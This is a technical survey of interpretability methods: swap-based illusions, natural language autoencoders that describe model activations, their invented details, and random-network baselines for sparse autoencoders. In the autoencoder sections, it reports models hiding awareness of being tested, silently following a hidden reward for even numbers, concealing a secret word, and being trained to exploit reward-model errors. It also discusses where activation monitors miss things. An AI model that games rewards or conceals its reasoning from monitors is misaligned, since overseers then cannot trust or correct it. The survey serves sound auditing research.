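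Suppose researchers run this network on the inputs 1 and 5, and want to make the first run behave like the second. Copying the third hidden number from the second run works, since that number normally carries the input to the output. Swapping along a direction that mixes the first and second numbers equally also works. It changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap uses the difference in the first number, which can't affect the output, to change the second number, which can affect the output but is always zero in normal use. The direction therefore looks like a working variable, although neither number normally carries the input to the output.

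Makelov and colleagues also looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names in two places: an MLP layer that seems to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream, which is the running total that all layers add to. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the average preference is gone, and a larger reduction means it has reversed.

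| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't itself affect later components, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual-stream direction is genuine. After replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, they found an MLP direction with a stronger effect, which suggests that such directions don't depend on what the layer has learned.

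### Wu and colleagues' reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, mainly object that the test for illusions also rejects genuine directions. In the three-number network, everyone agrees that the third number carries the input. But its direction also has a disconnected part, because raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. If researchers remove this part and swap only the rest, the output moves from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. The genuine direction therefore loses 80% of its effect, more than the 71% that the supposed illusion in GPT-2 loses.

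Wu and colleagues argue that this kind of overlap is normal. Earlier layers produce activations that vary in many directions, and some of these can be directions that later layers ignore. They regard the cases that Makelov and colleagues found as facts about how networks represent information and reject the word "illusion".

They also object to the measure of success. The 46.7% in the MLP layer corresponds to an interchange intervention accuracy of only 4.2%, so the model's answer rarely changed. A model whose confidence in a name drops from 50.5% to 50.25% has lost half its preference by Makelov and colleagues' measure, but it still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer. Three components that each shifted the preference by half would together reverse it.

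Makelov and colleagues reported similar illusions in experiments on facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Wu and colleagues object that these experiments trained a new direction for each pair of facts. Such a direction only has to turn one known answer into another, so its success is evidence for no algorithm more interesting than "return the other answer", and it probably won't work for other facts. This objection doesn't apply to the indirect-object experiment, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

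### What counts as an explanation

Wu and colleagues hold that an algorithm explains a model to the extent that swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. They want researchers to find the direction from many examples and test it on others. At 100% accuracy, they would call the algorithm a faithful explanation of the model's behaviour under the swaps tested. Makelov and colleagues also want the direction to keep its effect without its disconnected part, and to fit what researchers know about which components write the information and which read it. They found that the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name write to their residual-stream direction, and that this direction closely resembles the one that most affects the heads that copy names (cosine similarity 0.78). They recommend searching in the residual stream because earlier information at that token can reach later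 layers only through it.

The two sides disagree less about GPT-2 than their language suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They consider 4% a failure to find anything, so neither side accepts the MLP direction as an explanation of how the model chooses a name. They do disagree about directions that pass the swaps with high accuracy on new examples but depend on a path the model doesn't normally use. The carry in Llama appears to be an example.

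*Parasite Features* agrees with Makelov and colleagues that successful swaps are necessary but not sufficient, but for a different reason, which avoids part of Wu and colleagues' objection. It argues that a direction is suspect if it joins two things that the model processes independently, whether or not later layers ignore one of them. The paper acknowledges that independence is hard to define inside a network. Researchers can use grammar to judge it for gender and verbs, but they may have no such guide for an unfamiliar computation.

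Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in the three-number network, where a different choice of axes makes the illusory direction look genuine. They reply that in real models the boundaries between components are meaningful, because attention heads and MLP layers do different jobs. They also concede that the MLP layer might contain two real signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely, but swapping the whole layer can't rule it out, because two signals that cancel would also have no net effect.

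## Written descriptions of activations

A lens returns single words, but some newer systems describe an activation in whole sentences. Sentences can express how concepts are related, such as who lent a book to whom, and anyone can read them, but they are harder to score. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. The rebuilt activation can be accurate even if many of the description's claims are false.

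Unlike an NLA, which needs no questions or labelled answers, an earlier design called the activation oracle answers questions about an activation. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), each question contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activation to the oracle's own activations at those positions. They can train the oracle only on questions whose answers they know how to check, such as which tokens come before or after the one under study. A question can also give away its answer. For example, an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can make a plausible guess without reading the activation.

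### The training loop

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One becomes the verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, and the other becomes the reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. Training repeats four steps:

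1. The researchers run ordinary text through the original model and record an activation at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. They insert it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, and the verbalizer writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces its own version of the activation.
4. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer this version is to the original, and the reconstructor learns to come closer next time.

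The researchers scale the original and reconstructed activations to length 1, and the reward is minus the squared distance between them. If the original is (1, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4, so the reward is −0.4.

A verbalizer writes nonsense when it is first given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations, after which the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance. The loop then raised this to 60–80%. A penalty for drifting too far from the earlier writing style helps keep the text readable, but the reward does not require a description to be true.

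### Anthropic's checks

The two models could in principle develop a private code that gave words like "Korean" something other than their ordinary meaning. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on ordinary meaning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions contain information that the activation should hold, such as the topic of the text. Scores on all five tests improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. They point out that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five.

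Their behavioural checks are more demanding. When Opus 4.6 continues a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it tends to end the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructed activations to the model's activation. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and used the new rhyme about half the time. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

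Adding a "mouse" direction might make the model write "mouse" regardless of what it had planned, so a second experiment used an edit that didn't name the desired output. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, odd answers became more common than when they added a random direction. They took this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. The behaviour was fragile, and they apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

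Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading of the experiment. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers are penalized. A useful control would be to make the same edit to the description of an unrelated text. If the resulting direction worked just as well, the experiment would be evidence that the reconstructor can steer the model, but not that the original description was true.

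The check most directly relevant to safety is whether Claude recognises that it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive coding, and under 1% on ordinary conversations. This is any-of-k matching with k = 50. If the descriptions were independent, a rate of 26% would require only 0.6% of them to mention a test.

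The low rate on ordinary conversations is a good null control because the search there was just as wide. In another control, two of 50 coding transcripts from Anthropic staff counted as aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as a rough noise floor, but with so few transcripts the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Measured awareness also rose and fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from thoughts of being tested. When they rewrote eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness stayed level or fell on all of them.

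Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way to these changes. The experiments therefore support the claim that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use. The further claim that the model believes it is being tested depends on the verbalizer's wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and they recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

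### Identifying an activation without describing it

Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev took 1,000 activations from the open model Qwen3-8B, described each one, rebuilt an activation from the description, and looked for the closest match among the originals. The closest match was the correct original in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev treats this as confirmation that the loop from activation to description and back works, not that the descriptions are good.

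A poor description can pass a test that only requires matching it to the right activation among 1,000. In one example, the text is about Alice giving apples to Bob, while the description is about Sarah giving away marbles. The names and objects are wrong, but few of the other 999 activations are likely to involve a girl giving away countable things. Ten independent yes-or-no facts are enough to single out one activation in 1,000, because 2^10 is 1,024, so a description can pass even if the rest of it is false.

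Chalnev then compared the descriptions with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, with weights fitted to labelled examples. For each of six questions with two possible answers, a probe answered from the activation and GPT-5 answered from the description. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Question | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
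| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The comparison favours the probes, because each was trained to answer one question, while the same description is used to answer all six. The language result also reflects training only on English text, and a version trained on several languages reached 78.5%. Still, the probes show that the information was in the activations and that the descriptions often lost it.

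Chalnev's arithmetic test shows the same problem more clearly. For problems such as 4 × 7, the descriptions never contained the correct two-digit answer, although a probe could read the answer's first digit from the activation every time. A looser rule, which counts a description as correct if it contains the answer's first digit, gives a success rate of 52%. Most of those successes are probably luck, since the descriptions tended to contain numbers like 10, 12 and 15 whatever the problem was.

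In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026), Denamganaï measured identification separately from discrimination between true and false descriptions. The reconstructor from one of the released NLAs stood in for a human monitor. It turned two competing descriptions into activations, and the description whose activation was closer to the real one won. The correct description beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against descriptions that differed from it in a single false claim, it won only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

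Denamganaï attributes the difference to the training reward, which compares each reconstruction with one target and never requires a description to rule anything out. The proposed remedy is an additional reward for separating true descriptions from close but false ones. A human monitor would probably do worse than the reconstructor, because a human can't compare the result with the real activation.

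The 60.2% comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 73%. Denamganaï also had to assume that the NLA's own description was true. If the claim chosen for editing was already false, the test compared two false descriptions, and there was no reason to expect either to give a better reconstruction. The test may therefore underestimate how well reconstruction separates true claims from false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was weak and too inconsistent for checking individual claims.

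Šekrst and Geld, also writing in October 2026, make the general argument that a successful reconstruction proves the text contains enough information to recover the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers thought an internal "Texas" feature led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with a California feature, Claude answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the model's answer could have exposed the mistake.

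Reconstruction offers no comparable test, because the score comes from a model trained together with the verbalizer. The steering experiments do provide such a test, but only for the few descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited. An auditor who reads a new description has no such evidence unless they run the experiment themselves.

### When the text already gives the answer

A description can also be true but add nothing that a reader couldn't have got from the model's input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT, which use a language model to answer questions about activations. The test used factual questions from earlier papers that had evaluated these methods, such as what the currency is in a country that the input mentions. As a baseline, Li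 and colleagues gave the same language model the input text and the question, without any activations.

| | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Patchscopes did badly even under a lenient scoring rule. Following earlier practice, Li and colleagues inserted each activation at every layer of the answering model and counted a success if any of the outputs contained the answer.

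The activations are these methods' only source of information about the input, but the methods may be using them to recover the text and then answering from general knowledge. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a model to rebuild the input text from a layer's activations. Llama then answered the questions from the rebuilt text alone and averaged 64%, the same as LIT.

To separate what the two models know, they first taught the model under study invented facts about invented people, such as a favourite food, and left the answering model untouched. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact. When they taught the facts to the answering model instead, LIT gave the invented answers 12–45% of the time, although the model under study had never learned them. Some of these matches may be luck, since each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers, but 45% is well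 above one in ten.

The activations may partly explain the first failure. In a related experiment, a linear probe trained on the activations of a model that had learned such facts was right only 18–38% of the time, so the facts may have been hard for any method to read. Li and colleagues didn't test NLAs, but an NLA's verbalizer is also a full language model and can draw on its own knowledge in the same way. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports the same problem for activation oracles, whose apparent successes often came from paraphrasing text near the activation. Other answers were too vague to prove wrong.

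In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for questions on which NLAs beat the text-only baseline. They used Qwen3-8B to classify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. They gave it either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. Across 32 wordings of the questions, Qwen was almost always more accurate with the descriptions.

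This is good evidence that the descriptions contain information Qwen can't report when it reads the text directly. The text may still contain the answer, because Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone. The verbalizer was also trained extensively to describe texts, and may infer a book's period from whatever content it recovers. A stricter baseline would be another copy of Qwen trained to write the same kind of descriptions from the text.

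Another of their tests is about the model's behaviour instead of the text. Qwen sees 30 examples in which a black square marks the correct option, then answers a multiple-choice question in which the square marks a wrong one. When Qwen gets the question wrong, the researchers remove the square to see whether it caused the mistake. A judge then tries to tell from an NLA description whether the square was the cause. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training rounds, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method helped. The researchers suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done under other conditions.

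The best evidence that NLAs can find something absent from the text comes from *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used altered versions of open models, each of which had learned to conceal a secret word. They ran the same text through the altered model and the original, subtracted one activation from the other, and had the original model's NLA describe the difference. For most of the altered models, the descriptions revealed the secret word. The most informative activations came before the user's message, where the text was identical for every secret word. The verbalizer came from the original model, so neither it nor the text could have been the source of the word. The researchers report both how often a single description names the secret word and how often at least one of four does, so readers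 can see how much the extra tries help.

### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions contain false claims about the input at a substantial rate. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the theme were right more often than names and quotations, and the false claims were usually related to the text.

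*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One language model answered classification questions about the source text using only the description. Another split each description into separate claims and checked them against the source.

| NLA for | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
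|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

A description can contain false claims and still carry useful information. In one example, the source gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gives "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they share sounds and letters with the real surname, which may well help the reconstructor.

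The last column probably overstates how many claims are false. The checker is given only the source text, so a correct claim about the model's plans, such as an intention to rhyme with "rabbit", would count as unsupported. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* similarly uses "implausible" instead of "false" because a description that doesn't fit the text could, in rare cases, still be true of the computation.

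Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues later trained NLAs on three smaller models, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose along with the variance explained, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly even if neither causes the other, so these figures don't prove that better reconstruction requires more invention. They do rule out treating higher variance explained as a sign that the descriptions are becoming more truthful. Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions became less informative about books' periods and about methods for solving maths problems while reconstruction kept improving.

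Lek and colleagues propose a different training objective, Flow-NLA. They argue that the usual reward can fail to credit useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. If the reconstructor predicts east, the squared distance is 2, 2, 0 or 4, which averages 2. If the description correctly narrows the options to east and west, predicting east gives 0 or 4, which still averages 2, so the extra information doesn't increase the verbalizer's reward.

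Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, the original could have pointed north or east, and the reconstructor uses the description to decide which. In tests on the same three models, this objective kept much of the gain in useful information while slowing the growth of unsupported claims and reducing writing defects. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it still rewards descriptions for helping to predict the activation, not for being right about the source, so false wording can survive if it helps the prediction.

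Bazzani and Mossing reward truth more directly. In a short final phase of training, a language model judge rewards claims that the text supports and penalizes claims that the text contradicts. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate and did little harm on most other tests. When they applied the reward throughout training, however, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which predictably lowers the risk of being wrong. The judge also can't check claims about the model's own reasoning, which auditors most want to rely on.

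### Themes as leads in an audit

Anthropic advises reading NLA descriptions for their themes rather than trusting individual claims, and confirming any finding by other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated in the descriptions of several nearby tokens are more likely to be true. But this repetition is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbalizer produces all the descriptions.

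Used this way, an NLA helped researchers solve a real problem. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model began its reply. The researchers studied five such conversations, each with a different language, and references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. They therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples would have confirmed the problem even if most details in the descriptions were invented.

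They also tested NLAs in an auditing game, in which an AI auditor had to discover a model's motive. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one. SAEs didn't reliably help.

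The scoring rule may have affected the size of this gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause that credits evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rule undervalued it. Auditors with SAEs could also benefit from the clause, but they found less of this evidence. The NLA also started as a copy of the altered model, so its verbalizer may have drawn on what it had already learned about the reward-model errors. This matters less here than in Li and colleagues' experiments, because the auditor's task is to find out what the altered model learned, and the copy learned the same things.

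In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was prioritizing work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for monitoring. According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

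If such a monitor relied on NLA descriptions, a false alarm would waste some of an investigator's time, but a miss might go unnoticed. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, Claude's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested more often than the NLA measure detected it. The 50 sampled tokens covered only a small part of each long response, and even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Describing more tokens takes a lot of compute, because the NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator who believes NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts could treat the absence of a worrying description as proof of innocence.

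## Tests on random and untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If an interpretability method scores as well on such a network as on a trained one, the score alone is not evidence that the trained network has learned the structure the method reports. Researchers can run this control even when nobody knows the right answer, as in the middle layers of a language model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues ran it on untrained Pythia models and got perfect swap scores.

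Shuffled explanations and borrowed reasoning traces test whether a false description can pass, while a random network tests whether a high score is evidence that a feature was learned in training. Suppose a feature in a random network is active whenever the token "papers" appears, and the explanation is "the word 'papers'". That explanation is true, so the high score is correct. The score misleads only when a paper uses it to support the false claim that the network learned the feature in training.

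### From a dead salmon to control tasks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. At a 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on noise produce about 500 false positives.

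A stricter threshold removes this kind of error, but random networks pose a harder problem. A probe trained on the activations of a language model with random weights can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, including on new reviews, because the activations still carry information about which words a review contains. This accuracy isn't due to chance, so correcting for multiple tests won't remove it. Researchers need a comparison with a random network to see that the result doesn't depend on the language model's training.

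Adebayo and colleagues made this comparison for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. With some methods, the maps still looked plausible after the classifier had lost everything it had learned. Maps from other methods did change, so the check can be used to distinguish between methods.

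In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the network unchanged and randomised the task. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "runs" always a 3, and trained a probe to predict the labels. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 93% on arbitrary labels, its selectivity would be only 4 points, and the 97% would be weak evidence about the network.

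### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the control on SAEs, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model, which differ in their embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the input) and in their other weights.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
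| Randomised except embeddings | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | New random numbers each time a token appears | Learned |

They trained a separate SAE for each layer they studied and sampled 100 features from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and took the fuzzing test.

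The trained and randomised models got similar explanation scores, both far higher than the noise control's. The share of variance explained followed broadly the same pattern. Loss recovered can't be compared this way, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

The explanation scores also did not reflect a large difference between SAEs. Heap and colleagues shrank the dictionary from 64 times the width of the activations to twice the width, and allowed 4 active features instead of 32. The smaller SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly less well, but their explanation scores stayed about the same.

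The noise control suggests that random networks do so well because they process each token consistently. Even in a fully randomised model, "papers" gets the same embedding every time it appears. The later layers transform it in a random but fixed way, so the activation at "papers" stays recognisable. In the noise control, "papers" gets different numbers each time, so an SAE has no consistent pattern to find.

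In the simplest case, a single layer only multiplies an activation x by a random matrix W. Suppose x is a weighted sum of a few feature directions. Then x = Dz, where D contains the directions and z contains their strengths, most of which are zero. The layer's output is Wx = (WD)z, so the same features are active with the same strengths but point in new directions, which an SAE can also learn.

Random networks may also add sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed ready-made word vectors and Pythia's embeddings through a small random network and found that SAEs could then reconstruct them with sparser features. They leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve the structure of their input or mostly create it.

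### Single-token features and broader ones

The published examples from random models are simple. One feature activates on the token "lat", which appears in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Another activates on "Stark", in Tony Stark, Starkville and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The explanation for the second feature describes people or entities with authority over something, which misses the obvious pattern.

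Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Entropy is zero if the feature is active on only one token. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomised models it tended to stay low, so their features don't seem to become more complex with depth.

Heap and colleagues also compared each feature's entropy with its explanation score in the largest Pythia model. In the randomised versions, features that covered more tokens generally got worse scores. This trend was weaker in the trained model, where some features covered many tokens and still had good explanations. They conclude that only trained transformers produce the more complex semantic features, and that average scores hide this difference.

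Entropy is a rough measure of complexity, as they acknowledge. A feature that activates on two unrelated tokens has higher entropy than a single-token feature but is no more abstract. The sample of 100 features per SAE is also too small to give more than a rough estimate of how common complex features are.

Researchers at Anthropic had seen a similar contrast in 2023, when they trained an SAE on a single-layer model with random weights. Many of the SAE's features were active on single tokens. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find explanations that made much sense.

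One commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* used this history to play down the new result, arguing that random models score well because single-token features are the easiest for a language model to explain. The low entropy and the published examples support that explanation. But the average score still isn't good evidence of learning, because a trained model whose SAE found only single-token features would get a similar score.

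### Two versions of the claim

Heap and colleagues first published their study in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They wrote in the abstract that random and trained transformers "produce similarly interpretable SAE latents" (latents are the features an SAE learns) and that the results held across model sizes and layers. Readers could easily conclude that SAEs find much the same things in both kinds of transformer.

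The study appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. According to the new abstract, the scores are similar "in many settings", and high average scores don't by themselves guarantee that an SAE has recovered learned features. The abstract describes the usual metrics as useful but insufficient, and recommends routine random baselines and measures of how abstract a feature is.

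The later claim fits the data better. The first version already reported that entropy separates the trained models from the random ones, so the features were "similarly interpretable" only on a score that can't capture this difference. The experiments are good evidence against relying on the average score, but they don't show that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

### Recovering known features

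Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations, where the true features are known. They created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and built every activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active features to match the data.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found a close match for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, so the features were recoverable.

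When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. In this setup, the most common 8% of features supply about 55% of all activity. This helps explain how an SAE can miss most features and still reconstruct well, but the explanation doesn't apply when all features are equally common.

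Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simple data, because partly random versions of TopK do nearly as well as the trained version on real activations. But they infer this from the same scores that, in their view, cannot be used to tell whether an SAE has found the right features. TopK also recovered features best on a separate artificial dataset with more realistic correlations.

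### SAEs with random parts

Their experiments on real activations use trained language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and randomise part of the SAE instead of the network. This tests whether the scores depend on what the SAE has learned, whereas Heap and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on what the network has learned.

An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

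- The Frozen Decoder has random directions that never change. The encoder still learns when each feature should be active.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder also starts with random directions, but training can adjust them as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- The Frozen Encoder has random encoder weights, which largely determine the contexts that activate each feature. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn.

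In their 2026 ICML abstract, Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These pairs don't all use the same baseline. The table gives averages for the BatchTopK design at layer 12 of Gemma.

| | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
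| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly at editing. The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scored 0.73 on editing, did worse than the Frozen Decoder at probing.

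The word "match" is also too strong for the full set of results. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. With only three training runs of each SAE, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

### How much the baselines can still learn

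An obvious reply is that a partly random SAE is still a partly trained one. How much this matters depends on the score.

The interpretability score depends on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and it can still learn when the decoder is frozen. The Frozen Encoder is therefore a better control than the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scored 0.88 in the main text and appears to be the source of the interpretability figure in the abstract. Guessing would score 0.5, and only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features scored above 0.7. The trained SAE's average score was 0.90.

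Even that 30% may not be due to chance. A random encoder still takes its input from a trained language model, where similar contexts have similar activations. If a feature is active only for the few contexts that best fit its random weights, those contexts may well share a theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues found such shared themes for arbitrary combinations of neurons in BERT.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder can learn more than its name suggests. A feature's direction can be 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore give a feature a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

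Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given true feature lies within reach (a similarity of at least 0.8) of any of the 73,728 random starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They take this as formal evidence that an SAE can do well without learning meaningful directions. But a feature with a similarity of 0.6 could still account for much of the SAE's performance.

Their own results suggest that the learned part matters for causal editing. As they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and then 0.681. When they froze the directions completely at the same kind of starting point, the score was 0.562.

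Editing scores should also be measured from a floor above zero. The score averages whether an edit changes the intended fact, such as which country Paris is in, and whether it leaves other facts alone, such as the language people speak there. An edit that does nothing fails the first test and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the Frozen Decoder's score of 0.554 is a gain only about a quarter as large as the trained SAE's. At layer 19, the best baseline scored 0.509 and the trained SAE 0.512, but the SAE itself barely did better than an edit that does nothing.

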